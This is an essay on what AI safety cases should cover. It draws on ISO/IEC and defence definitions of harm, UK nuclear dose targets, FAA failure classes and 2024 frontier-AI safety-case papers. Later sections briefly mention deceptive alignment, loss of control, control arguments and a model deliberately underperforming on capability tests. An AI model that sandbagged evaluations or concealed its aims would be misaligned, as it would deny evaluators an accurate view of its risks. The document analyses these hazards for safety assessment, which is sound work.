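# Everyday harms and catastrophic accidents: what "safety" covers in AI safety cases

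## What a safety case is and what its scope decides

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In Britain, nuclear operators, railways, offshore oil companies and defence contractors write safety cases, and a regulator or customer judges whether the argument holds. Developers of the most capable AI models have taken up the idea since about 2024, but people who work on it disagree about what a safety case should cover. Some would limit it to rare disasters, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, or people losing control of a system. Others want the safety case, or at least the word "safety", to also cover harms from ordinary use, such as software that rejects job applicants because of their sex.

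*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, which led the British nuclear industry to adopt safety cases in 1965. The change was part of a move away from detailed rules. A regulator would set the goal, and the operator, who knew the plant better, would work out how to meet it and argue that it had done so. Other industries followed after disasters of their own: the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people.

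That record supports safety cases less than it seems to. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but concede that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating, and that industries have mostly adopted them because they seem sensible. Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, a danger raised in the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006.

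### The terms

Most writers quote a definition from military procurement. Defence Standard 00-56, which the UK government writes into contracts with its suppliers, requires them to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one stated use in one stated environment. The wording is the same in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), which writers on AI often cite, and in the 2023 issue of the same document. Because a case covers only the stated use and environment, a sound case for a trained forester using a chainsaw does not support using the same chainsaw in a school.

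*Safety aspects* (2014), also called Guide 51, was written by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A wet floor is a hazard, and the risk depends on how many people cross it and how badly they fall.

Harm is harder to define, because the drafters had to choose what to count. Guide 51 counts injury, damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment, and the 2007 defence standard has nearly the same list. By 2023 the Ministry of Defence had added psychological injury and dropped property and the environment, so that harm now means an adverse impact on people. (The 2023 definition of "hazard" still mentions equipment and the environment, which may be a leftover.) None of these definitions sets a minimum number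 of victims, so a single crushed hand is a harm. None mentions rights or equal treatment either. A woman who loses a job offer because of her sex has suffered no harm under these definitions, unless the rejection also makes her ill. The drafters were thinking of ships, aircraft and consumer goods, so their lists settle little about what AI safety ought to mean, but they do show that what counts as harm is a decision that a committee can revise.

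ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so something can be safe and still carry risk. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, based on the current values of society. The guide treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, whereas British practice sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. ISO/IEC also warn that the public tends to hear "safe" as "protected from all hazards", and they advise drafters to name the objective instead wherever they can, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". An AI developer who followed that advice would state which harm it had guarded against instead of calling a model safe.

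### How engineers build a case

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim. The overall claim is about the whole system. Narrower claims together support it, and evidence such as test results, calculations and inspection records supports the narrower claims. The writers state the context alongside the claims: which version of the system they mean, who uses it and where, and what they take "acceptably safe" to mean.

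Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, turns this into a diagram. It calls a claim a goal, a piece of evidence a solution, and the method of splitting one goal into several a strategy. Context, assumptions and justifications have symbols of their own. The writer keeps breaking goals down until each of the lowest ones can rest directly on evidence. Take an invented example, a hospital that wants software to sort chest X-rays so that radiologists read the most urgent first:

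- **Top goal:** the sorting software is acceptably safe for adult chest X-rays in this hospital's emergency department. *Context:* software version 2.1; a radiologist reads every image in the end; the hospital has listed two hazards. *Strategy:* argue over each listed hazard in turn.
  - **Goal 1:** the risk from an urgent image landing at the back of the queue is tolerable, and the hospital has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.
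    - **Goal 1.1:** the software recognises at least 98 in 100 collapsed lungs. *Solution:* a test on 1,000 of the hospital's own images of collapsed lungs.
    - **Goal 1.2:** no image waits more than two hours, whatever its rank. *Solution:* six months of reading times.
  - **Goal 2:** the risk from a software outage is tolerable, and the hospital has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.
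    - **Goal 2.1:** staff can go back to reading images in order of arrival within five minutes. *Solution:* records of three drills.

A reviewer can challenge any step of this argument, for instance by asking whether the test images resemble those of patients who arrive at night. But a reviewer who accepts every step has learned about only two hazards. If the software recognises collapsed lungs less often in women, that is a risk of injury and belongs under Goal 1, which then needs a separate sub-goal for each sex. But the argument doesn't cover a case where the software ranks patients from one district lower, so that they wait a few minutes longer but nobody's health suffers. To include that complaint, the hospital would first have to change its definition of harm or its list of hazards.

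### The hazard log and ALARP

Engineers keep the list of hazards in a hazard log, which they update throughout the life of the system. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) says the log should include events that could conceivably happen as well as those that already have. For each hazard, the log records the possible accidents and their severity, an estimate of probability, the control measures, and the reason for accepting any remaining risk. Each agreed control has an owner, and best practice is to keep an entry open until every control is in place.

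When engineers decide to leave a hazard aside, they close its log entry rather than delete it, mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and write down why. If the hazard belongs to another project, they transfer it and record the transfer. A developer who followed this practice could leave discrimination out of a safety case but would still have to log it, give a reason, and name whoever had taken it on.

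Accepting a risk usually means showing that it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees British nuclear sites, explains it to its inspectors in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. An operator must keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble needed for the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Whether the operator can afford the measure is irrelevant.

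ONR want the argument to be mainly qualitative, but a calculation can support it. If a measure costs *C*, lowers the probability of an accident by *Δp*, and the accident would do harm worth *H* in money, the operator may refuse the measure only when

*C* > *k* × *Δp* × *H*

where *k* is the factor that makes a disproportion "gross". No court has fixed *k*. John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher ones. So if a measure takes one chance in a thousand off a £100 million accident, the reduction is worth £100,000, and at a factor of ten the operator could refuse only if the measure cost more than £1 million.

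ALARP and tolerability are separate tests. According to ONR, a risk can be ALARP and still unacceptable, or small enough for most people to accept before the operator has done everything practicable to reduce it. The 2007 defence standard was less strict about low risks and required no ALARP demonstration if a risk was low enough. This difference matters for minor harms, because ONR reads the law as applying the ALARP duty to small risks too, although inspectors will spend little time on them.

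### The word and the document

Disputes about scope tend to conflate what "safety" should mean with what a single document should argue. Someone may think discrimination is a safety matter and still want it argued in a separate document, with reviewers who know employment law. Others may not count it as a safety matter but want one document to cover both. The Safety-Critical Systems Club already has a term for this broader kind of document. It uses "assurance case" for any reasoned argument that a system will operate as intended, and counts safety cases and security cases as two types. Habli and colleagues propose something similar for AI, with safety, privacy and equity in one overall argument.

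The Ministry of Defence recommends a single safety case where possible. A single case may be simpler and so easier to understand, but it may also grow until nobody can follow it. This advice has limited bearing on the AI dispute, because every hazard in a military safety case threatens people's lives or health. It is about combining many hazards that do one kind of harm, and does not address whether to combine different kinds of harm.

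The 2023 standard also limits its coverage of reliability, operational effectiveness and environmental damage to situations where they put people at risk of death or injury. AI developers could borrow this rule, which would cover bias in a diagnostic tool but usually exclude bias in a hiring tool.

### What "everyday versus catastrophic" mixes together

The phrase "everyday harms and catastrophic accidents" contains at least four contrasts, and engineers already keep most of them apart. For example, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP815 Element 4* (2026), its policy on risk assessment and safety cases, lists the nature of a hazard, the likelihood of harm and the severity of harm as separate entries in a risk profile.

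Severity is how bad a harm is, and frequency is how often it happens. The kind of harm is what gets damaged: a body, a mind, property, rights or social standing. A bruise and a death are the same kind of harm at different severities. If most employers in a country bought one hiring tool that shut out an ethnic group, the harm would be very severe even if nobody was physically injured. Kind and severity are easy to confuse because the usual examples of discrimination are mild and the usual examples of physical harm are deadly.

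The fourth contrast is how harm arises. The 2023 defence standard requires contractors to look for hazards from failures, from the unwanted effects of normal functions, and from unauthorised electronic interference, whether deliberate or accidental. Guide 51 adds "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Its examples of users are children, the elderly and people with disabilities, so the term is probably aimed more at mistakes than at malice, though the definition does not rule malice out.

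Four AI cases fall in quite different places:

| Case | Severity | Frequency | Kind of harm | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Limited for each applicant | Possibly daily | Rights, income, social standing | Normal working, if the tool repeats a pattern in its training data |
| Fatal misdiagnosis | One death | Rare per scan, regular across many hospitals | Body | Failure |
| Help with a bioweapon | Thousands of deaths or more | Very rare | Body | Misuse; the model does what the user asks |
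| Loss of control | Anything up to the largest scale | Very rare in its catastrophic form | Potentially every kind | Open to dispute: a failure of training, or a system working well towards the wrong goal |

The misdiagnosis is harder to classify than the hiring tool and the bioweapon, which differ in every column. Death is the most severe physical harm one person can suffer, and safety engineering routinely works to prevent single deaths, yet nobody would call one a catastrophe. Single deaths also add up. In an invented example, software that causes one death in every 10,000 scans and reads five million scans a year kills 500 people a year. A one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a weapon killing 500,000 people has the same expected toll. A regulator could count the deaths from the software but would have to estimate the risk from the weapon without ever having seen it used.

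Loss of control fits the vocabulary least well, but engineers have tried to include it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) presents a sample safety argument whose hazardous events include deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the ability to help with chemical or biological weapons.

"Leave everyday harms out of the safety case" could therefore mean any of four rules. A severity threshold of thousands of deaths in one event excludes both the hiring tool and the misdiagnosis. A rule that covers only bodily harm excludes only the hiring tool. A rule that covers only failures excludes the bioweapon and usually the hiring tool. A rule that covers only rare events excludes the hiring tool, and also the misdiagnosis once enough hospitals use the software. Each rule needs its own defence. For example, the objection that nobody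 can put discrimination and injury on one scale is a reason to limit the kind of harm covered, but not to leave out a fatal misdiagnosis.

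## How nuclear and aviation engineering set the scope of safety

Nuclear and aviation regulators made most of the choices about what counts as safety decades ago. Both limit safety to certain kinds of harm but set no minimum severity. The same nuclear principles cover a slightly raised radiation dose and a reactor accident, and the same aviation principles cover an uncomfortable cabin and a crash. Writers on AI safety cases often treat these industries as models, but some of the regulators' reasoning depends on facts about reactors and aircraft that aren't true of AI.

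### The nuclear definition

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body that writes nuclear safety standards. Its glossary defines nuclear safety as achieving "proper operating conditions", preventing accidents, and limiting their consequences, so as to protect workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation risks (IAEA, 2022). Because the definition includes proper operation, it covers harms that occur when nothing has broken, such as thin shielding that exposes a technician to slightly too much radiation every working day.

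The word "radiation" limits the scope, so if the same technician falls off a ladder, the agency would call that conventional industrial safety. The agency also separates safety from security, which deals with intentional acts such as theft and sabotage, but admits that the distinction is not exact. Safety covers harm from radiation exposure "whatever the cause", so a saboteur who breaks open a radioactive source creates a problem for both. The agency lists several areas where the two overlap, including access controls, the design of sources and emergency plans.

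The glossary does include wider kinds of harm elsewhere. The agency has a term, used in emergency planning, for the psychological, societal and economic consequences of a nuclear emergency. It also reproduces a treaty definition of "nuclear damage", written for compensation claims, that includes lost income. The agency evidently knew about these harms and counted them where it had a use for them. A safety case doesn't have to cover the same harms as a compensation claim, and AI developers could make the same distinction.

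### The British targets

In Britain, inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) to help them judge nuclear safety cases. The principles cover nuclear safety, radiation protection and radioactive waste. They leave out conventional hazards, such as falls from ladders, unless these directly affect one of those three areas. ONR also regulates conventional safety on nuclear sites, but it doesn't use this document to do so.

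ONR gives inspectors nine numerical targets. Most of the doses in these targets are in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of radiation dose weighted for the likely harm to the body. The average person in Britain receives a little under 3 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources.

| Target | What it limits | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yearly dose to any one person on the site, normal operation | Radiation workers: 20 mSv (legal limit); other staff: 2 mSv | Radiation workers: 1 mSv; other staff: 0.1 mSv |
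| 2 | Average yearly dose to a group of radiation workers, normal operation | 10 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| 3 | Yearly dose to anyone off the site, normal operation | 1 mSv (legal limit) | 0.02 mSv |
| 4 | Dose from a fault that the design must withstand | On site: 20 to 500 mSv; off site: 1 to 100 mSv; more for rarer faults | On site: 0.1 mSv; off site: 0.01 mSv |
| 5 | Yearly risk of death from accidents, anyone on the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
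| 6 | Yearly frequency of any single accident, by dose on the site | From 1 in 10 (2–20 mSv) to 1 in 10,000 (over 2,000 mSv) | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 7 | Yearly risk of death from accidents, anyone off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 8 | Yearly frequency of all accidents at one facility, by dose off the site | From once a year (0.1–1 mSv) to 1 in 10,000 (over 1,000 mSv) | From 1 in 100 to 1 in 1 million |
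| 9 | Yearly risk of accidents that kill 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a new facility to meet the basic safety level, and the operator must still reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Inspectors should consider shutting down an older plant that misses the level. It may keep running only if the operator can show that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term.

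The basic safety objective marks the start of the "broadly acceptable" region. If the risk is below it, inspectors need not ask for improvements and can check only that the operator's argument holds, although the operator must still meet the ALARP duty. Apart from the two legal limits, the figures are guides to judgement, and ONR warns inspectors not to get drawn into arguments about refining a calculation so that its result just meets a target.

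Targets 1 to 3 cover normal operation, and Targets 4 to 9 cover faults and accidents. Target 4 connects the two groups by allowing a member of the public to receive at most 1 mSv from a fault expected to start more than once in 1,000 years, the same as the legal limit for a whole year of normal operation. The maximum rises to 10 mSv for faults expected to start between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and to 100 mSv for those expected between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years.

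Under Target 8, accidents with larger potential consequences should happen less often. At the basic safety level, a facility may give someone nearby up to 1 mSv once a year, 10 mSv once in ten years, 100 mSv once in a hundred years or 1,000 mSv once in a thousand. Each of these averages 1 mSv a year, so up to 1,000 mSv the scale treats a dose ten times larger as ten times worse. An accident in the lowest band might lead only to extra radiation surveys and perhaps advice about eating local produce.

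ONR can compare routine doses with accidents, and trade one off against the other, because it can convert both into a risk of death. It estimates that 1 mSv a year carries a yearly risk of about 5 in 100,000. At that rate, a worker receiving the full 20 mSv every year would run a risk of about 1 in 1,000, which is also ONR's limit of tolerable risk for workers. Normal operation causes most of the risk to people on British nuclear sites, so ONR set the accident level for them at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. An operator may propose a different split between routine and accident risk if it can justify one.

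### The target for 100 deaths

The idea behind Target 9 came from a 1990 report on the proposed Hinkley Point C power station. The safety authorities drew on its findings to suggest that an accident causing a hundred to several hundred deaths should happen no more than once in 100,000 years.

Such an accident can fall within the targets for individual risk even if it would kill many people. Suppose an accident has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 and would kill 100 people at random from a population of 50 million. Each person's yearly risk of dying in it would be 2 in 100 billion, which is 50,000 times lower than the level at which inspectors stop asking for improvements.

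ONR expects most of the 100 deaths in Target 9 to come from very low doses to very large populations, which in practice means cancers that nobody could trace individually to the accident. Operators add up these deaths over 100 years and count only people in the UK. ONR also uses the death toll as a proxy for environmental damage and clean-up costs, which the target doesn't measure. A disaster under Target 9 can therefore consist mainly of tiny additional risks to each of millions of people. This is a reason to doubt that anyone can distinguish AI catastrophes from everyday harms by how badly each person is affected.

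### The 2026 draft

The consultation draft of ONR's revised *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) applies only to nuclear safety, like the 2014 edition. Under the draft, a safety case should justify the controls for normal operation as well as for faults and accidents. The safety case should connect with the separate cases for security, environmental protection, the safeguarding of nuclear material and non-nuclear health and safety. It should exclude operational performance unless that affects safety.

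In one of its new principles, ONR asks operators to coordinate the different requirements so that they do not compromise one another and none dominates the design. Inspectors may also need to consider ordinary accident risks when they judge whether a nuclear risk is ALARP. In a hypothetical example, a new shield would slightly reduce the radiation dose to maintenance staff, but fitting it would take months of work at height. A reviewer who looked only at radiation would approve the shield, even if the work at height was the greater danger.

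The draft also changes how ONR deals with very small doses. The targets become "risk indicators", Targets 5 and 7 merge, and "regulatory focus levels" replace the basic safety objectives. ONR would not normally use inspectors' time on anything below a focus level. In the consultation paper, ONR (2026) proposes raising the yearly figure for people off site from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv, and the figure for staff who don't work with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv. The figures for accidents that kill 100 people or more would stay the same.

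By the conversion in the 2014 edition, 0.1 mSv a year is a risk of about 5 in a million. This doesn't fit the draft, which still puts the upper limit of "broadly acceptable" at 1 in a million and describes the focus level as marking that limit. The 2014 objective of 1 mSv for radiation workers didn't match the limit either. ONR's reasons for the new off-site figure include how accurately anyone can measure doses in practice, which is sensible to consider when deciding where to send inspectors. Measurement accuracy doesn't change what counts as harm, and the operator still has a duty to reduce small doses. AI regulators could likewise ignore most minor harms in practice without defining them as outside the scope of safety.

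The consultation closed on 18 September. ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December 2026 as the aim for publication, and in early December the new edition was still a draft. The numbers may change again after publication. Even a mature industry with good measurements needs a political decision about how much risk to accept, and a government taskforce argued in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that the government should make that decision instead of leaving it to individual regulators. In the official response, the UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), ministers promised an independent panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the existing framework. ONR intends to update its risk framework when the panel reports.

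### The aviation ladder

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, 2024) describes one acceptable way for airliner manufacturers to show that on-board systems are safe. The manufacturer identifies "failure conditions", such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and classifies each by its effects. The class determines how often the failure is allowed to occur.

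| Class | Typical effects | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Passengers suffer inconvenience | No requirement |
| Minor | Some physical discomfort; slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Physical distress and possibly injuries; much more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | A few people other than the flight crew suffer serious or fatal injuries, or the crew can no longer work reliably | About 1 in 10 million or less |
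| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

The FAA began to attach probabilities to failures in 1982, when airliners were acquiring more and more systems whose failure could cause a crash. Its main aim was to keep these added systems from raising the probability of a catastrophic accident. That aim leads to an inverse relation between how severe a failure's effects are and how probable the failure may be. An airline can tolerate a cabin that sometimes gets too warm, but flight controls that failed as often would regularly destroy aircraft.

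Regulators usually derive the lowest figure from accident records. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. That leaves one accident per ten million hours as the budget for all system failures together. If an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, each can have a hundredth of the budget:

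10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of 100 failure conditions is a round assumption, and the result is less informative about the total than it may appear. If a fleet flew 100 million hours and all 100 conditions occurred exactly at the permitted rate, the fleet would have ten catastrophic accidents.

The FAA requires manufacturers to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that seems, and to design the aircraft so that no such failure is catastrophic. A calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently improbable. For minor failures, the manufacturer need not calculate anything, because the FAA regards common industry practice as sufficient. Including mild harms on the severity scale therefore adds little to the manufacturer's work, which weakens the worry that a broad AI safety case would overwhelm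 reviewers with trivial hazards.

Some life-threatening hazards are not on the ladder. The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment and emergency lighting because evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out the probability of the relevant failures. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The FAA also doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by crews and mechanics. Manufacturers consult pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists about whether a crew would notice a failure and deal with it in time. AI developers who can't estimate the probability of a hazard can cite this as a precedent for testing it another way while still calling it a safety matter.

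The FAA puts other kinds of harm in the bottom class. A seat-back screen that plays the wrong film has no safety effect, even if it annoys every passenger on every flight. But the manufacturer must show that the screen won't start a fire or give someone an electric shock. The FAA checks whether each effect of a failure threatens the aircraft or people's bodies, so one piece of equipment can have some faults that matter to safety and others that don't.

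### Military and space projects

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), covers a longer list of harms. It defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, loss of or damage to equipment or property, or environmental damage. Contractors sort potential accidents into four severity categories. The highest, "catastrophic", includes a single death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, and a financial loss of at least $10 million. The lowest includes injuries that don't cause anyone to miss a day of work.

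NASA uses nearly the same definition, but its *System Safety Handbook* (2011) adds that each project's stakeholders must specify who and what must be protected and which consequences count. For instance, if nobody expects to recover a spacecraft, losing the hardware may matter only because it ends the mission.

An engineering scale can include several kinds of harm, but someone has to decide how they compare. A committee put $10 million of damage in the same category as a death to tell contractors which accidents to worry about most, though no measurement shows that the two belong together.

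The meaning of "catastrophic" varies just as much. One death is enough under the military standard, while the FAA requires two. ONR's target for large accidents starts at 100 deaths, and people who write about catastrophic AI risk often mean thousands or more. Depending on the definition, an AI safety case limited to catastrophes could leave out minor injuries or almost everything that has ever gone wrong with an aircraft.

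### Discrimination against passengers and staff

None of these definitions covers an airline that turns away a passenger because of his religion, or a nuclear operator that refuses to promote women. Other laws cover these cases. US federal law forbids airlines to discriminate against passengers on grounds such as race, sex and religion, and the Department of Transportation enforces this ban separately from the FAA's certification of aircraft. In Britain, a woman who is denied promotion because of her sex can take her employer to a tribunal under the Equality Act 2010.

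Nuclear regulators do deal with unequal exposure to physical danger. The legal dose limits apply to each person, so an operator that exposed its cleaners to 30 mSv a year could not defend itself by pointing to a low average across the site. Separate legal limits protect particular groups of people. The FAA's probabilities are averages over the life of a whole fleet, and such averages can conceal a risk that falls mainly on one group. A developer checking whether diagnostic software fails more often for women could therefore learn more from the nuclear targets than from the aviation ladder.

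The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses discrimination by aircraft systems that use AI in an ethics-based assessment. Its concept paper on machine learning (2024) places this assessment beside those for safety and information security, all under the heading "trustworthiness". The ethics assessment draws on a checklist from the European Commission's expert group on AI that includes non-discrimination and fairness. EASA asks applicants to avoid unfair bias in their data and models insofar as it could harm performance and safety.

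Cockpit speech recognition that misheard pilots with certain accents could endanger a flight, so the safety assessment would have to cover it. Rostering software that gave the same pilots worse shifts would raise a question of fairness, and perhaps of employment law. EASA followed the concept paper in November 2025 with a formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, meant to help the industry meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Like the concept paper, it treats ethics as a separate topic alongside technical assurance and human factors. EASA has thus brought discrimination into the approval of AI systems without placing it on the severity scale.

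### How far the precedent reaches

The nuclear targets show that a single safety case can cover both frequent mild harms and rare disasters, which answers one argument for leaving everyday harms out of AI safety cases. Nuclear operators write such cases, and ONR and its predecessors have published principles for judging them since 1979. A developer of medical software could copy much of the structure by setting one limit on the risk to any individual patient and another on faults that injure patients in many hospitals at once, with stricter requirements for the worse outcomes.

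Harm from the biased hiring tool is much harder to compare with an accident. ONR can compare a routine dose with an accident because it can convert both into a risk of death, but there is no agreed conversion for a lost job offer. A committee could decree one, as the Pentagon did for damaged equipment. But the Pentagon was mostly pricing its own property, and job applicants may reasonably object to a developer pricing their rights.

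However, the fact that nuclear and aviation engineers leave out discrimination doesn't imply that AI developers should. If a nuclear operator discriminates, its managers are responsible, and they could do the same in any other business. ONR's principles cover harm from radiation, which is distinctive of nuclear technology. A hiring tool's bias comes from the product, so a rule of covering the technology's distinctive harm would arguably put discrimination near the top of the list. That rule is of little use for a general-purpose model, which has no single distinctive harm because other companies may build it into a hiring tool, a medical device or a weapon design program.

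People who want AI safety cases to cover only catastrophes would also dislike some consequences of copying the engineers' boundaries. The FAA doesn't include sabotage among the external events that manufacturers must consider, and the IAEA assigns intentional acts mainly to security. A developer who followed them could discuss bioweapons in a security case and fatal misdiagnoses in the safety case. The IAEA's phrase "whatever the cause" would allow misuse to be included in both the safety and security cases, but neither field provides a template for a safety case that is mainly about deliberate attacks.

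Numerical scales are even harder to apply to loss of control, because there is no accident record from which to derive a budget. The engineers' additional tests for the worst accidents are more promising. ONR lets inspectors concentrate on the hazard itself when it is very large or when the risk is poorly understood. The 2026 draft also asks operators to show that they have "practically eliminated" accidents with large or early releases of radiation, meaning that such accidents are physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. An AI developer could try to argue similarly that a model lacks the ability or the access to escape human control. That argument would be about what the model can do, and probabilities would at most support it.

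Neither scale extends to the largest disasters people fear from AI. The FAA puts two deaths and 500 deaths in the same class, and ONR's highest target covers everything from 100 deaths upwards. Extending ONR's target on the assumption that an accident ten times worse should be ten times rarer would allow an accident that killed a million people at most once in a billion years. ONR has never proposed such a figure, and it is hard to imagine how an AI developer could show that it had met one.

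## The case for limiting AI safety cases to catastrophes

The best-known proposals for AI safety cases set numerical limits on the risk of catastrophe from frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. A developer would have to argue that such a model is very unlikely to cause a disaster, but could leave out the harm it does in ordinary use.

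### Two papers from 2024

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to show that their AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The probability over the whole deployment must stay below an acceptable limit, for example 0.1%, and worse catastrophes should ideally have lower limits.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four types, and illustrate them by asking how someone could be sure a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be a baby who can't walk (inability), may be in prison (control), or may be firmly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness). If none of these applies, the manager of a security service may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). For AI, the manager would be another AI system whose judgement is at least as credible as that of human experts. They expect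 developers to move through the four types in this order as models become more capable. None of their sixteen example arguments gets the top rating on all three of practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a much stricter limit, under which a model poses an unacceptable risk if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) or more per year. For a model deployed for one year, the 0.1% limit would allow a probability 10,000 times higher. Both limits are illustrative, and it is doubtful whether anyone could show that a model meets the stricter one. There is also no settled threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues' examples of catastrophic risk start at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and include serious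 disruption to the social and political order.

Both papers allow for safety cases that cover harms other than catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues say that their definition applies only to their report and that other people could use the term for harmful bias. Buhl and colleagues chose to focus on catastrophic risks because AI companies' existing safety policies concentrate on them, and they add that safety cases could address other risks too. This is a good reason to start with catastrophes, but it doesn't justify excluding other risks, because the companies wrote those policies themselves.

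### An inability argument, step by step

To make an inability argument, a developer picks an outcome to avoid, works out how someone might bring it about, and designs a test that a dangerous model would pass. To rule out help with bioweapons, for instance, Clymer and colleagues imagine a terrorist who asks a chatbot for detailed instructions. The developer could then test whether the model correctly answers more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development. These questions are a "proxy task", a safe substitute for the dangerous one.

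Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through a longer example about cyberattacks. Some of them worked at the British government's AI Safety Institute. Their argument runs from a claim about the whole model down to a test score, and they say where each step could fail:

| Level | Claim | What could break the step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | The model poses no unacceptable risk in its setting | A risk that nobody listed, or acceptable risks that add up to an unacceptable total |
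| Cyber risk | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | A new kind of attack that does harm before anyone can respond |
| Way of causing harm | The model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure | An easier method of attack that governments keep secret |
| Proxy tasks | The model can't help a non-expert find or exploit weaknesses in practice systems at apprentice level | Evaluators who pick tasks that the model does badly |
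| Test results | The model scored no higher than an apprentice | Poor prompts or tools, or a model that underperforms on purpose |

The practice tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, where the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. They are easy to mark, because the player either finds the string or doesn't. Setting the pass mark is harder, because evaluators need to know how well real non-experts and apprentices do without the model, and volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals would. Evaluators also have to give the model good tools, prompts and extra training. Otherwise, a low score may mean only that they failed to bring out its abilities.

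This method works for known kinds of attack, but nobody can write tests for attacks they haven't thought of. For those, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline. The plan fails if the developer has released the model for download, because people can keep their copies. Goemans and colleagues also concede that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

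They don't put a number on the overall claim because they think a figure would suggest a rigour that current methods lack. They ask only for "no unacceptable" risk and leave others to decide what is acceptable, so their template gives a reviewer no figure to compare with the 1-in-10-million limit.

Inability arguments were always likely to be temporary. Clymer and colleagues note that a model able to do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly judged in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) that capability tests were enough to rule out irreversible loss of control for the models of that time, but that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more capable ones. It planned to sketch partial cases instead, focusing on loss of control and autonomy.

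Feakins and colleagues list several sketches that AISI researchers have published since, including one that relies on control measures and one in which AI systems debate each other. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the methods as nascent and finds too little guidance on how to use the results of a risk analysis in a safety case.

### Reasons for the limit

Neither of the 2024 papers argues at length for leaving everyday harms out. But there is a fairly strong argument for doing so, partly based on their material:

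1. A safety case exists to settle a yes-or-no question, usually whether to release a model.
2. Nobody can repair a catastrophe, whereas a developer can usually notice and correct everyday harms after release.
3. Few people can judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and their time is scarce.
4. Other laws already deal with everyday harms.
5. Reviewers can check a narrow claim more thoroughly than a broad one.

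So a safety case should cover only catastrophes.

Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as a basis for "go/no go" decisions, and everyday harms fit such decisions badly. A model with many millions of users will almost certainly give some of them biased or hurtful answers, so a claim that it never does would almost certainly be false on the day of release. But other decisions matter besides release. Buhl and colleagues want developers to keep updating the safety case after release, and Feakins and colleagues want it to run from the start of development until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design process, not because the aircraft flew successfully in tests. A developer that already has to keep revising its safety case could also revise a section on bias.

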